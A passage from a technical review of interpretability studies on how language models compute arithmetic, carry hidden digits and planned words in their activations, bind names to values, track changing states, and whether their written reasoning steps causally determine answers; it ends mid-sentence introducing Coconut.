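Together, these neurons carry out addition, though each one appears to follow an odd rule. In questions about the time of day, one neuron takes two readings. The first is strong when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the second is strong when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. The neurons fall into groups, and each group writes to the circle of a single period. For "four hours after 18:00", the contributions within each group that the researchers plotted add up to an arrow that points close to the angle representing 22, the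 correct answer.

Researchers still disagree about how far such a mechanism generalises. A consistent procedure should work for all numbers of a given length, whereas a collection of rules may have gaps. When only the 28 neurons were active, most of the additional errors were in sums of two large numbers. But Feucht and colleagues think they probably missed some neurons with long periods, so the errors may come from their selection of neurons rather than from a gap in the model. A fairer test would be to look for clusters of errors in the unaltered model and check whether the neurons that usually cover those numbers are missing or weak.

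### Separate circuits for each digit

Baeumel and colleagues looked for structure at an intermediate level, with separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds of a three-digit sum. They scored each MLP neuron by how well its activation distinguished different additions at one digit position. A neuron that is similarly active for 157 + 431, 237 + 361 and 767 + 211, which all have 7 + 1 in the units, is a candidate for the units group.

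They then exchanged one group at a time between two problems, a base and a donor. If the base is 123 + 456 = 579 and the donor is 123 + 562 = 685, exchanging the units group should change the base answer to 575, the tens group to 589 and the hundreds group to 679. The intervention covered several middle and late layers (15 to 24 in Llama 3 8B for pairs like this one). No problem in the main experiment required a carry. The table gives the share of 200 pairs in which the model's answer changed to exactly the predicted number.

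| Model and task | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, addition | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, subtraction | 49% | 19.5% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B, addition | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| Llama 3 70B, subtraction | 20.5% | 7.5% | 10.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B, addition | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B, subtraction | 64% | 53% | 54.5% |

The changes were fairly specific. When the researchers exchanged the hundreds group in Llama 3 8B, the predicted answer to addition problems gained 45.6 percentage points of probability, while no other mixture of base and donor digits gained more than 5 points. Exchanging the units group had a less specific effect. The predicted answer gained 30.9 points, and the number that also had the donor's tens digit gained 10.6 points.

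The exchange also disrupted the model's calculation to some extent. In the units experiment, the original answer lost 78.9 points, but the mixtures of base and donor digits gained only about 49 in total. The other 30 went to answers that the hypothesis does not explain. Baeumel and colleagues also tried seven cutoffs for including neurons in a group and report the best one for each case, so the reported effects are probably somewhat inflated.

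The base and donor share a number, so the test can't fully distinguish transferring a digit of the result from transferring a digit of an input. Replacing the 6 in 456 with the 2 in 562 gives 3 + 2 = 5 in the units, the same as copying the last digit of the donor's result. One example in the paper avoids part of this problem by changing both numbers. With 347 + 231 = 578 as the base and 261 + 512 = 773 as the donor, exchanging the units group gave 573. Transferring only the second number's last digit would have given 7 + 2 = 9 in the units.

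These groups are also much larger than the set of 28 neurons. In Llama 3 8B, the digit groups together contained on average 60.3% of the MLP neurons in a layer. They are larger partly because Baeumel and colleagues chose neurons that respond to the digits, whether or not they affect the answer, while Feucht and colleagues chose neurons that write to directions already known to affect it. A much smaller number of neurons may therefore account for most of each digit group's effect on the answer.

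Representing numbers as separate digits is also compatible with representing them on circles, since the circle of period 10 encodes exactly the units digit. Carries are harder to explain this way, because the units affect the tens, as in 4 + 17. Baeumel and colleagues report that sums with a carry use the same mechanisms as sums without one. But no method in the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues isolated the carried 1 well, so how it reaches the next digit remains unclear.

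Addition and subtraction seem to use largely different neurons. In Llama 3 8B, the two operations shared between 9% and 20% of their 100 highest-scoring neurons for each digit position. Yet when Juan and colleagues used the directions for a printed sum to swap the answers to subtractions in Gemma, or the reverse, they recovered 77.3% of the usual effect. These results come from different models, but one model could show both if it computed sums and differences separately and stored the results in a similar form.

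### Partial products in multiplication

Multiplying longer numbers requires more intermediate values. In 12 × 34 = 408, the tens digit depends on both 1 × 4 and 2 × 3, which add up to 10. The hundreds digit depends on 1 × 3 and on the 1 carried over. With four-digit numbers, a digit in the middle of the result can depend on all the digits of both inputs.

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai et al., 2025) analyzes a small transformer that could multiply four-digit numbers without writing out its work. It had learned from examples with written steps, which were gradually removed during training. Its attention combines pairs of digits into partial products at earlier tokens, stores them there, and retrieves them at the later tokens where they are used to compute the result.

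A network trained only on problems and final answers failed to learn these long-range connections. It learned to multiply when it was also trained to predict the running sum of the partial products. This is good evidence that the network had failed because it lacked that intermediate step. It does not show that large pretrained models multiply in this way. They may handle easy cases by other means. For example, Sonnet 4.5 seems to treat "times 2" as doubling.

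### Why swaps of number words failed

The swaps of 21 and 42 succeeded, so it is surprising that no swaps with number words succeeded in the larger J-lens test described earlier, also from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In that test, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, including most of those with countries.

For each kind of word, the researchers chose four items and wrote four types of question that could apply to any of them. They exchanged the J-lens coordinates in the same way for every question. Swapping months had partial success, and swapping animals had very little.

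The swaps mostly failed when the original word was only weakly present in the J-lens before the swap. The researchers measured this presence by the cosine similarity between the activation and the word's J-lens vector, which was highest for countries and lowest for number words. This explains why the number swaps had little effect, but not why the number words were so weakly present.

Anthropic's researchers offer two explanations. The model may calculate with small whole numbers outside the J-space, as it seems to do with the 4 and the 17. Or it may represent the numbers in the kind of shared format that the J-space is meant to capture, but in directions that differ from the J-lens vectors for number words. The second explanation is plausible given the geometry above. The J-lens vector for "seven" represents the model's tendency to say that word, and it need not match the combination of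 size and angles that the model uses to calculate with 7.

Neither explanation can apply to all numbers, because J-lens swaps did work on 21 and 42. They also worked when Sonnet 4.5 had to report the number of characters in a line of text. Swapping the directions for counts in the forties with those for counts in the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65. When it had to give only the first letter of the count, the same swap changed "F" to "S".

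In all these successful cases, the model had computed the number, whereas the number words in the larger test were already in the prompt. A number that the model only has to read may not need to enter the J-space. This can't fully explain the difference, because the prompts also named the countries, and those swaps succeeded.

Researchers could repeat the number swaps with directions from DAS or from differences of means. If one set of directions changed the answers to all four types of question, the model would have a shared format for small numbers that the J-lens misses. If each type needed its own directions, separate calculations outside the J-space would be the better explanation.

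## Values kept for later tokens

Gemma4-12B-it prints the answer 57 as two tokens, a 5 and then a 7. While processing the 5, it could work out the sum again from the prompt or reuse what it computed one token earlier. Apart from the printed 5, anything computed at the earlier token can reach the later one only through the attention cache. So if altering the number computed at the earlier token leaves the 5 unchanged but changes the 7, the model must have kept the rest of its answer in the cache.

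### Holding back the second digit

Juan and colleagues ran this experiment with the 22 directions they had learned with DAS, at the last token of the prompt after layer 43. Swapping all 22 replaces the whole answer, so it doesn't show whether some directions are used for the digit the model is about to output and others for the digit after it.

To separate them, the researchers used the way the model picks a digit. The model multiplies its final activation by one output vector for each digit from 0 to 9, and only the differences between the ten scores determine which digit it picks. The differences between the ten output vectors span nine directions. The researchers rotated their 22 directions within the space they span until nine of them contained all the overlap with those differences and the other 13 had none. Adding any mixture of the 13 to the final activation would change all ten scores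 by the same amount, so the model would pick the same digit. The nine can be called the visible part and the 13 the hidden part.

The hidden part is hidden only from the output vectors. The few layers after layer 43 could still turn a hidden change into a visible one before the model prints its digit, so we need to test whether they do.

Suppose the base prompt is 17 + 14, with the answer 31, and two donor prompts have the answers 52 and 57. The experimenter takes the visible part from one donor and the hidden part from the other:

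*h' = h₃₁ + visible part of (h₅₂ − h₃₁) + hidden part of (h₅₇ − h₃₁)*

The first digit should be 5 with either donor, so the two parts imply different answers only for the second digit. The table shows what the model printed, averaged over additions and subtractions given as text or images.

| Visible part from | Hidden part from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | 52 | 52 in 79.9% of cases |
| 52 | 57 | 57 in 69.2% of cases, 52 in 3.7% |
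| 52 | An unrelated number | 57 in 8.9% of cases |

The probability of the 5 was 0.963 when both parts came from the same donor and 0.965 when they came from different donors. The hidden part therefore had almost no effect on the first digit but determined most of what followed. Swapping all 22 directions from a single donor succeeded in only 79.9% of cases, so 69.2% is close to the most this swap could achieve.

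A hidden part from an unrelated number still affects the output, despite the 8.9%. In another test, the two donors differed in both digits, such as 52 and 67. The model combined the 5 from the visible part with the 7 from the hidden part, printing 57, in 51.6% of cases. When the hidden part came from an unrelated number, the model printed that number's last digit after the 5 almost as often, in 49.1% of cases. The second digit follows whichever number the hidden part encodes, and about one unrelated number in ten happens to end in a 7.

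### Following the number through the cache

To trace the route, the researchers made the swap once, at the last token of the prompt, and kept the attention cache from that pass. They then supplied the 5 themselves and let the model process it without further changes. The 7 was the most likely next digit in 77.6% of 1,536 trials. On average, the 7 had a probability of 0.737 and the 2 had 0.040. When the hidden part came from a different number that also begins with 5, the probability of the 7 was only 0.020.

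Every run received the same 5, so the difference must have come through the cache. The prompt still contained 17 + 14, so a model that recalculated the sum would have favoured a 1.

The effect also appeared at the expected depth. Because the swap was made after layer 43, the altered number could affect the next token only from layer 44 onward. Juan and colleagues measured how closely the swap's effect on the visible directions at that token resembled the difference between ordinary runs with the answers 52 and 57. The cosine similarity was 0.11 at layer 44 and 0.72 at layer 45, and reached a median of 0.85 in the final layer. The model seems to retrieve the hidden number late and convert it into a visible digit within a layer or two. They did not identify which attention heads do this.

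An experimenter could easily miss the hidden part. Swapping it alone produced the donor's complete answer in only 3–6% of cases, and anyone who scored only the next token would have dismissed it. A search limited to the number circles would also have missed most of the effect. The 11 directions closest to the circles recovered only the 23% reported earlier, and the other 11 recovered about 7%, so most of the effect required both sets together.

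Juan and colleagues believe that the hidden part holds the whole number in an abstract form, and its geometry gives this some support. After aligning the hidden parts from two kinds of problem, they matched a number left out of the alignment to the right one of 20 candidates in 75.5% of cases. When they used 13 random directions that are equally hidden from the output, the match was right in 38.3% of cases. Similar geometry appeared when the model only had to repeat a number, so it isn't specific to calculating.

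The swaps support a narrower claim, that the model stores at least the second digit. No answer exceeded 99, so only one digit was left once the model had printed the first. Storing only the 7 would explain the results as well as storing 57. Longer answers would help to decide between these explanations, and so would a task in which the model has to use the stored value in a further calculation.

The experiment gave the same pattern in a second model, Ministral-3-14B, although the directions learned there controlled the answer much less often. When both parts came from one donor, the model printed that donor's answer in 28.6% of cases. When the hidden part came from the other donor instead, the model printed that donor's answer in 31.3% of cases, and the probability of the shared first digit fell only from 0.979 to 0.971. Swapping the hidden part therefore redirected the answer about as often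 as the learned directions could control it at all.

### Choosing a word before its turn

A word can also depend on one that comes after it. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an" instead of "a", a model must have some information about the word "accountant" before it outputs the article.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for calling this planning. The first is forward planning, in which the model represents a later word and that representation causes it to print the word. The second is backward planning, in which the same representation also causes the model to choose earlier words that lead up to the later one. A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent Austin, and this may be why it later prints "Austin". But it would print "is" next whatever the capital was called, so this would be forward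 planning only.

The researchers tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. The two smallest always chose "a", the more common article, while the largest chose "an" in over 80% of the cases that required it. The researchers then used transcoders to look for features that represented the coming noun and were active at the word "is". They switched these features off where a model had chosen the right article, and multiplied them by five where it had chosen the wrong one. Switching them off made a correct "an" less likely, and boosting them made it much more likely, while boosting random features did not help. Switching off or boosting the noun features had little effect where the right article was "a", presumably because the models choose "a" by default.

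The features for the noun seem to work largely through later features that select the article, rather than through a simple overlap between the direction for "accountant" and the output vector for "an". To check for such an overlap, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions while holding all the other features at their original values. The effect shrank considerably, and boosting now hurt as often as it helped.

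A second explanation is that the model treats "an accountant" as a single unit. That is less plausible for another task in the study, "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model must work out that one dog remains in order to choose "is". Most of the models below 14 billion weights could do the subtraction but did not use the result to choose the verb, producing phrases like "there are 1 dog". The largest model used the result for both the verb and the number.

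### Planned rhymes

The first line of a rhyming couplet limits which word can end the second, and that word may be ten tokens away. In an example from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude read "The soldier marched into the night," and completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The J-lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line. When Anthropic's researchers swapped the directions for "fight" and "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead. Since "morning" comes before the rhyme, the planned word had changed an earlier one, as backward planning requires.

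The researchers made this swap at every token, including the one just before "coming". The result shows that the planned rhyme influences the word before it, but not that the model chose the rhyme at the start of the line and kept it until that point. To show that, they would have to make the swap only at the start of the line.

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same behaviour on a larger scale. They gave the Qwen-3 models 985 opening lines on 43 topics, and the largest model completed about 60% of them with a perfect rhyme. In the larger models, the planning was rather loose. Features at the end of the first line encode the sound to rhyme with, such as "-ayed", but this sound has little influence on how the model begins the second line. Near the end of that line, other features become active and direct attention back to the end of the first line. Attention then copies the rhyme sound over,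 and the model picks a word that fits. Until then the sound stays in the cache, much like the second digit in Gemma.

To test this account, they weakened the rhyme features at the end of the first line and strengthened those from a different couplet. The larger models then rhymed with the new sound in about 40% of cases. This is good evidence of planning, because these models often fail to rhyme even without the intervention.

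If the model planned backward from the rhyme, the altered second lines should lead up to the new rhyme better than the original ones did. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by removing the last word from both versions and letting the model finish each, while still pushing it towards the new sound. The model found a word with the new rhyme about equally often in both. The intervention had changed words in the middle of the line, but those changes apparently didn't prepare for the new ending. The comparison may miss some preparation, since many lines can end in almost any rhyme.

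The models sometimes planned over shorter distances. In a minority of couplets, the largest model had an active feature for a particular word, such as "night", before it wrote "in the night". When the researchers strengthened features of this kind while models continued simple children's stories, the models often produced the word, and the larger ones sometimes built a whole phrase around it, such as "had a recurring dream". The change from "coming fight" to "morning light" in Claude is also confined to a short phrase, so it may be the same kind of local planning. But Hanna and Ameisen cite a longer example from Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which changing a planned "rabbit" also changed the words leading up to it. These few examples are not enough to establish how far ahead the Claude models usually plan.

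### A sum worked out while copying

Digits and rhymes eventually appear in the output, but a model can also work on something unrelated to the text it is writing. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on evaluating 3² − 2. Halfway through "crookedly", the J-lens showed "arithmetic" and "math", then "nine" in later layers and "seven" in still later ones. In the final layers it showed "edly", the rest of "crookedly".

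Anthropic's researchers repeated this with many expressions. When the model was told to think about an expression, its value appeared at the top of the readout in a substantial share of trials, compared with almost none when there was no such instruction. The share was generally higher in larger models. Telling the model to ignore the expression lowered the share, but not to zero. Merely mentioning something could make it appear almost as often as telling the model to focus on it, so the readout is weak evidence that the model was deliberately keeping the value in mind.

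Nothing in the copied sentence depends on the 7, so the experiment shows that the value can be decoded, but not that the model uses it or carries it from token to token. Either a fresh calculation or copying could make "nine" appear before "seven" at a single token, because attention in each layer reads what earlier tokens held at that depth. A more informative version would have the model give the result after the sentence, and would swap "seven" for another number only at the copied words. If the model then gave the other number, it would have kept the value while writing something else.

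### A count with two uses

The character-count experiment from the last section comes closer to this, because Anthropic's researchers varied what the model had to do with the same value. Two of the tasks were questions about the count, and the third was to continue the passage, breaking its lines at the same width. In all three, the researchers swapped the forties for the sixties in the same way.

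| Task | Tokens where the J-lens shows a number | Result before the swap | Result after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | None | A line break in about the right place | The same line break |
| Report the count | 20 | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the count | More than 20 | F | S |

The swap should have turned 46 into 66, so the reported count was off by one. The J-lens tends to show neighbouring numbers together, which may explain the error. At the end of a line of 40 characters, for example, it also gave 39, 41 and 43.

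The first-letter result is more informative because the model did not print a number there, so the swap can't have worked just by making certain numbers more likely as output. Later layers had to compute the first letter of the new count's name. Across 11 passages, the answers to both questions reliably matched the new count, while the line breaks did not move.

The model needs some information about the length of its lines to break them at the right width. It apparently doesn't get that information from the J-lens directions for numbers. The failed swap adds little support for this conclusion, because no numbers appeared in the readout during this task, and swapping two directions that are barely present changes almost nothing.

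The first section's swap of "Spanish" for "French" doesn't have this problem, because "Spanish" appeared about equally often in every task. That swap changed the author the model named but not the language it wrote in. Across the same eight passages, the model also noticed a French sentence that the researchers had inserted into the Spanish text, even though the swapped directions indicated that the surrounding text was French too. But the researchers altered only the tokens of the question, so when the model continued the text or looked for the odd sentence, it could still read the language from the unaltered tokens of the passage.

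Both experiments indicate that a model can use the same fact through more than one route. The routes may use different directions at the same token or read the fact from different tokens, so changing what a model reports about a value does not necessarily change everything else it does with that value.

### Attaching a value to a name

A model that keeps several values at once also has to track what each one belongs to. Suppose a prompt says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, then asks which city Bob lives in. The model has to retrieve Thailand rather than France, then answer "Bangkok". Facts about countries are stored in its weights, but the link between Bob and Thailand appears only in the prompt, so the model has to keep it in its activations.

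Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models do this with a kind of tag, which they call a *binding ID*. Alice and France receive matching tags, and Bob and Thailand receive another matching pair. When the question mentions Bob, the model looks for the country whose tag matches his. The tag is a vector that the model adds to its representation of the word:

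*activation at "France" = vector for France + country tag 1*

*activation at "Thailand" = vector for Thailand + country tag 2*

The names have their own tags, which may be different vectors from the country tags. A tag is an intermediate because it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it only indicates which items belong together and doesn't encode a fact about the world.

Under the formula, if we subtract the first country's activation from the second's and average over many prompts, the particular countries cancel out, leaving tag 2 minus tag 1. Feng and Steinhardt estimated this difference from 500 samples in LLaMA-30B. They added it to the first country's activation and subtracted it from the second's, which should swap the tags but leave the countries in place. The model should then place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. The table gives the share of answers that still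 matched the original prompt.

| Tags exchanged | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| Names only | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Accuracy near zero means the model consistently gave the other person's answer. With two countries to choose from, a model that had lost track of the pairs would still be right about half the time. Swapping both sets of tags restored the original pairs and nearly all of the accuracy, so the swaps had not simply damaged the activations. Random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 97% or higher.

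The score corrects for answers that the model favours in general, then compares only the answers that belong to the two countries in the prompt. It is well suited to testing which country goes with which name, but it doesn't show how often the model would have printed one of those answers on its own.

Feng and Steinhardt tested a simpler explanation, that the model matches the first name with the first country and the second with the second by word order. They altered the position information that the model uses in attention so that the two names, or the two countries, traded places. The answers barely changed, apart from a general preference for countries that appeared later. The tags may well originate from word order, but once the model has assigned them, it no longer needs the positions to find the match.

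The tags are also fairly general. In prompts with three people and three countries, the researchers replaced the tags with ones estimated on the same task or on other tasks. The model answered 88% of questions correctly with tags from the same task, 80% with tags from a task about fruits, 71% with tags from one about coloured shapes and 47% with tags from short biographies, compared with 33% for guessing. The effect became more reliable in larger models. However, Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task that a model solves by a different mechanism.

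Tags affect how to interpret other swaps. Suppose an experimenter replaces the whole activation at "France" with one from a donor prompt. If the new activation comes from the donor's first country, it brings in a new country with the tag that Alice's country should have. If it comes from the donor's second country, it has the tag for Bob's country. The model might then fail to link the new country to Alice, and the experimenter could wrongly conclude that the activation does not encode the country. Donor and base tokens should therefore match in role as well as position.

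*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) extends this line of work to beliefs, and calls the retrieval of earlier information a lookback.

### Values that change as the text goes on

Alice's country stays the same throughout the prompt, but other values change. If someone repeatedly swaps the positions of three cups, a model asked for the final order has to account for every move. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) trained and fine-tuned language models to predict where each object ends up after a series of such rearrangements.

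The obvious method is to update the order after each move. Suppose the cups start as A B C, and the moves alternately exchange the first two positions and the last two. After four moves, the cups have gone through the following orders:

*A B C → B A C → B C A → C B A → C A B*

In a single forward pass, this method needs at least one layer for each move, so a long series of moves would need more layers than the model has.

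The paper reports that models learn other procedures. One of them, the *associative algorithm*, combines neighbouring moves before applying them to the cups. Exchanging the first two positions and then the last two has the same effect as moving the first cup to the end. The model can combine moves 1 and 2 this way at the same time as moves 3 and 4. Combining the two results gives "move the first cup to the end, twice", which turns A B C into C A B. The number of rounds of combining grows much more slowly than the number of moves, so 16 moves need only four rounds.

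The other procedure, the *parity-associative algorithm*, first rules out half the possible orders. Each exchange of two cups switches the order between two groups, called even and odd. After four exchanges the order must be even, which leaves A B C, B C A and C A B. The model then uses the associative method to choose among these three.

The procedures give the same final order, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the model used, but their intermediate results differ. A model using the associative method at some point represents the combined effect of moves 3 and 4 separately from the moves before them, while a model that updates the order step by step never does.

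To test this, we can use a donor series in which all four moves exchange the first two cups. Moves 3 and 4 then cancel out, and the donor's final order is A B C. If we transfer only the combined effect of those two moves into the base run, the model should answer B C A, the base run's order after two moves. This differs from both the base answer, C A B, and the donor's. If no such transfer produces this answer anywhere in the network, but swapping the running order changes the answer as predicted, the model probably updates the order step by step.

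## Steps written as text or passed on as vectors

Once a model has written "21" as a step toward 49, it can get that value from the text or from its own internal computation. An experimenter has to find out which one the answer depends on.

### Removing the silent copy

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports an ablation that disrupts silent steps in general rather than one chosen intermediate step. At each token, Anthropic's researchers found the ten J-lens vectors most active in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and removed the activation's component along each one. They did this across a band of layers, and the extent of the band differed between light, medium and heavy settings. They left out the vectors for any words among the ten most likely next tokens in the unaltered run, so that the ablation would not just stop the model from saying what it was about to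 say.

Sonnet 4.5 normally answers nearly all of the 50 two-hop prompts correctly, but under the heavy setting its accuracy fell almost to zero. Its predictions on ordinary text changed much less. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the model kept far more of its score when it wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. The researchers conclude that writing a step down reduces the need to hold it in the J-space.

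That is plausible, but the GSM8K result doesn't establish that the model draws its answer from the written numbers. The ablation exempts likely next tokens, which favours written reasoning. When the model is about to write "21", the ablation doesn't remove that number, whereas a model that answers directly is never about to write 21, so the ablation can remove it everywhere. Written reasoning also breaks a problem into easier steps and gives the model a chance to correct mistakes.

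The ablation also damages much besides middle steps. In tests on 14 tasks, the ablated Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as before on multiple-choice exam questions, finding an answer in a given passage and judging sentiment. But it did much worse than the unaltered Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, on translation, summaries, sonnets and TriviaQA, where many questions require only one recalled fact. The collapse on two-hop prompts shows that the model depends on something in these directions, but the swaps of bridge entities are better evidence of what that is.

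### Patching a step that the model has written

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, tested written steps with swaps that predict a particular answer. They gave two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B, lists of facts about made-up words. A prompt might contain these three:

*The dax of Blick is Grunkum. The wem of Grunkum is Tarvo. The wem of Pellin is Sorb.*

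The base prompt asks for the wem of the dax of Blick, and the model writes "Step 1: Grunkum", "Step 2: Tarvo" and then the answer, Tarvo. In the donor prompt, the dax of Blick is Pellin, so the model writes "Step 1: Pellin". The experimenters replaced the residual stream at the tokens of "Grunkum" with the one saved at "Pellin", at a single layer, and let the model continue. The model should now answer Sorb, the wem of Pellin, if it builds on its written step, but it should still answer Tarvo if it had already worked through the chain while reading the prompt, because the facts in the base prompt have not changed.

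The chains had two to six steps, with 50 problems of each length. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane kept only the runs with a correct answer in the requested format, which left 224 of 250 runs for the larger model and 120 for the smaller one. The table gives their results for Qwen3-4B.

| What the experimenters changed | Share of trials that gave the predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Activations at the written step, layer 8 | 76.9% |
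| Activations at random other tokens, layer 8 | 11.3% |
| Activations at the fact in the prompt | 83% |
| Activations after the model had answered | 0% |
| The name in the written text | 88.2% |

In another control, they inserted a name from a different problem, which appeared nowhere in the prompt. The model gave that name as its answer in only 1–15% of cases, so inserting a name is usually not enough to make the model output it.

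The patch worked about equally well at layer 4, but it had no effect by layer 20 of 36. In the smaller model, the effect disappeared between layers 12 and 16 of 28. Later tokens apparently get their information about a written name from the lower and middle layers, so changing the upper layers at that name has no effect. In the lowest layers, a patch is almost the same as retyping the word, so Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane treat the layer 8 result as their main one.

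They also conclude that editing the text, the usual way to test written reasoning, overstates how much the answer depends on that reasoning. When both methods were tried on the same steps, only the edit produced the predicted answer in 111 cases, and only the patch did in 14. The gap was largest on two-step chains, at 20 percentage points, and shrank to 7 points on six-step chains.

But the patch may also understate the dependence. A patch at layer 8 leaves the original name in the layers below, where later tokens can still attend to it, while an edit changes the name at every layer. Even the patch to the fact in the prompt, which was meant to show the largest effect a patch could have, scored five points less than the edit. At least some of the gap probably exists because the patches replaced too little.

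Qwen3-4B followed the patched step in 75–79% of cases at every chain length. At its best middle layer, Qwen3-1.7B followed it in 54.8% of cases overall, but the rate fell from 68.4% on two-step chains to 29.7% on six-step chains. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane take this as a sign that the weaker model's written steps come to only narrate as problems get harder.

Copying may be a simpler explanation for some of the fall. The last written step is already the answer, so a model can follow a patch there by copying the patched value. The last step accounts for about half of the patches on two-step chains but a sixth on six-step chains, so copying would raise the score more on short chains, even if the model ignored all its earlier steps. Separate results for each position in the chain would show how much of the fall comes from copying.

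### Answers that are readable before the reasoning

A model is more likely to know the answer before it starts reasoning when the question uses familiar facts rather than made-up ones. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) gave Gemma-3-4B-it 400 questions and told it to think step by step. They then searched for the correct answer in the activations at the tokens before the reasoning. Text written later cannot affect those activations.

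For one question, the model had to name the capital of the country where the Sydney Opera House stands. At the question mark, the J-lens ranked "Canberra" first from layer 25 of 34, before the model had written "Australia". The table covers the questions the model answered correctly. An answer counts as readable if the lens ranked it first at any layer, on any token before the reasoning.

| Type of question | Correct answers out of 100 | Readable with the logit lens | Readable with the J-lens |
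|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | 80 | 89% | 92% |
| Two facts about a celebrity's country of birth | 44 | 39% | 43% |
| Deduction, or tracking a changing situation | 73 | 53% | 63% |
| Putting several objects in order from clues | 61 | 7% | 5% |

With so many layers and tokens to search, some hits could be accidental, so Zahedi and colleagues also looked for a wrong answer of the same kind, such as Lisbon instead of Madrid. The wrong answer ranked first for at most 5% of the questions in the first three groups. For the ordering puzzles, it ranked first more often than the right one (16–20%), so the model probably has to write out its reasoning to solve them.

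Zahedi and colleagues made no edits in this experiment, and they point out that they have not shown that the model uses the early answer. The written steps in the other groups may therefore still affect the answer. Their two-hop experiment on the same model repeats what Merin found in Qwen2.5-7B. The state containing a city such as Dallas was readable at both the city's token and the last token. Swapping in another state at the city's token produced the new state's capital in 92% of pairs, but the same swap at the last token did so in at most 8%.

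A model that can answer immediately may still take its final answer from what it has written. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, provides evidence of this from addition problems. The study used Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model whose developers also released versions from earlier stages of training. An early version was trained to imitate example answers, and the final version was also trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can check.

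Without written reasoning, the early version got 99 of 100 additions right and the final version got 98. Dalton then gave both versions the reasoning that the early version had written for the same problems, cut off just before its final answer. The early version now got 89 right and the final version 91, close to the 90 problems on which that reasoning had led to the right answer. With reasoning written by the final version, which was right on 97 problems, the early version got 96 right and the final version 95.

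In ten problems, both versions could answer correctly without any reasoning, but the early version's reasoning had ended in a wrong answer. After reading that reasoning, the early version repeated the wrong answer all ten times and the final version seven times. In those cases, the written reasoning overrode an answer the models could get right from the question alone. The supplied text may already have contained the digits of the wrong sum, in which case the models only had to copy them, but they would still have been relying on the text.

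Dalton also interrupted the reasoning at many points and asked for the answer immediately. The models could often answer before the reasoning began, but their accuracy then fell sharply and recovered only near the end. Halfway through, at most 19% of the runs in any combination of versions had reached a point after which every later answer was correct. At 80% of the way through, at most 44% had. The model may still have had the answer when accuracy dropped, since a half-finished calculation can prompt it to give a partial result instead. But the drop shows that a model able to answer at the start has not necessarily settled on that answer.

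A model may well compute an answer silently as well as write one out, and either could make up for the loss of the other, as in self-repair. Deleting one would then change little, so an experimenter has to make them disagree. Zahedi and colleagues suggest swapping the silent answer at the question's tokens and checking whether the written reasoning changes or only the final answer. It would help to repeat the swap with the original reasoning supplied word for word. The model would be relying on its silent computation if it then gave the swapped-in answer, and on the text if it gave the original one.

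### A carry inside the model and on the page

Dalton also tried to change a single intermediate value in a written addition, the carry from one column to the next. In the base problem, 1247 + 1526 = 2773, the units carry a 1 into the tens. In the donor problem, 3151 + 4232 = 7383, the units also end in 3, but there is no carry. The test is strict because a swap that transfers only the carry should change the model's answer to 2763 and leave the other digits the same.

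Probes at the end of the prompt gave some reason to expect success. Averaged over layers, their accuracy was 71% in the early version and 74% in the final one at detecting whether a column receives a carry, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common case. But two-thirds of the way through the reasoning, the probes scored only 57% and 61%, so the carry was hardly readable there.

Dalton trained Boundless DAS on 1,024 pairs of four-digit problems. The learned subspaces took up about half of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions. Even so, on 64 new pairs the swap produced the predicted answer only 1.6% of the time in the early version and 12.5% in the final one. Moving the activation along the probe's direction had no more effect than moving it in a random direction. Replacing whole activations at the eight tokens before the column, at layer 27 of 32, never produced the predicted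 answer.

The explanations suggested for the failed carry swaps in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark could also apply here. Dalton adds that the models may spread the carry over many tokens and layers, or that the interventions may have been in the wrong places.

Another possible explanation is that once the model has written "carry 1", later tokens can reread those words, which a patch at other tokens leaves unchanged in the attention cache. One of Dalton's experiments on the final version fits this. Blocking attention to the line that adds the carry changed the column's digit only slightly more often than blocking a random line. But also blocking the line before it, where the model usually works out the carry, changed the digit clearly more often than blocking a random pair of lines. Blocking both lines affected other digits too, so the effect may not be due to the carry alone.

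Replacing the written reasoning therefore changed the answer where the internal swaps failed, but it was a much larger intervention. Dalton replaced the entire reasoning, whereas the internal swaps changed only a few tokens' activations at one layer. A fairer comparison would change one written carry from 1 to 0 and check whether only the next digit changes to match. Patching the activations at the words that state the carry, as Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane did with their written steps, would then show whether the internal swaps failed because they targeted the wrong place.

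### Passing on a vector instead of a word

Text is a narrow channel between forward passes. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 can convey at most about 17 bits, while the activation behind it has thousands of entries. Some researchers have therefore trained models to pass on the activation itself. The best-known method is Coconut, which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024. It changes what the model receives as its next input:

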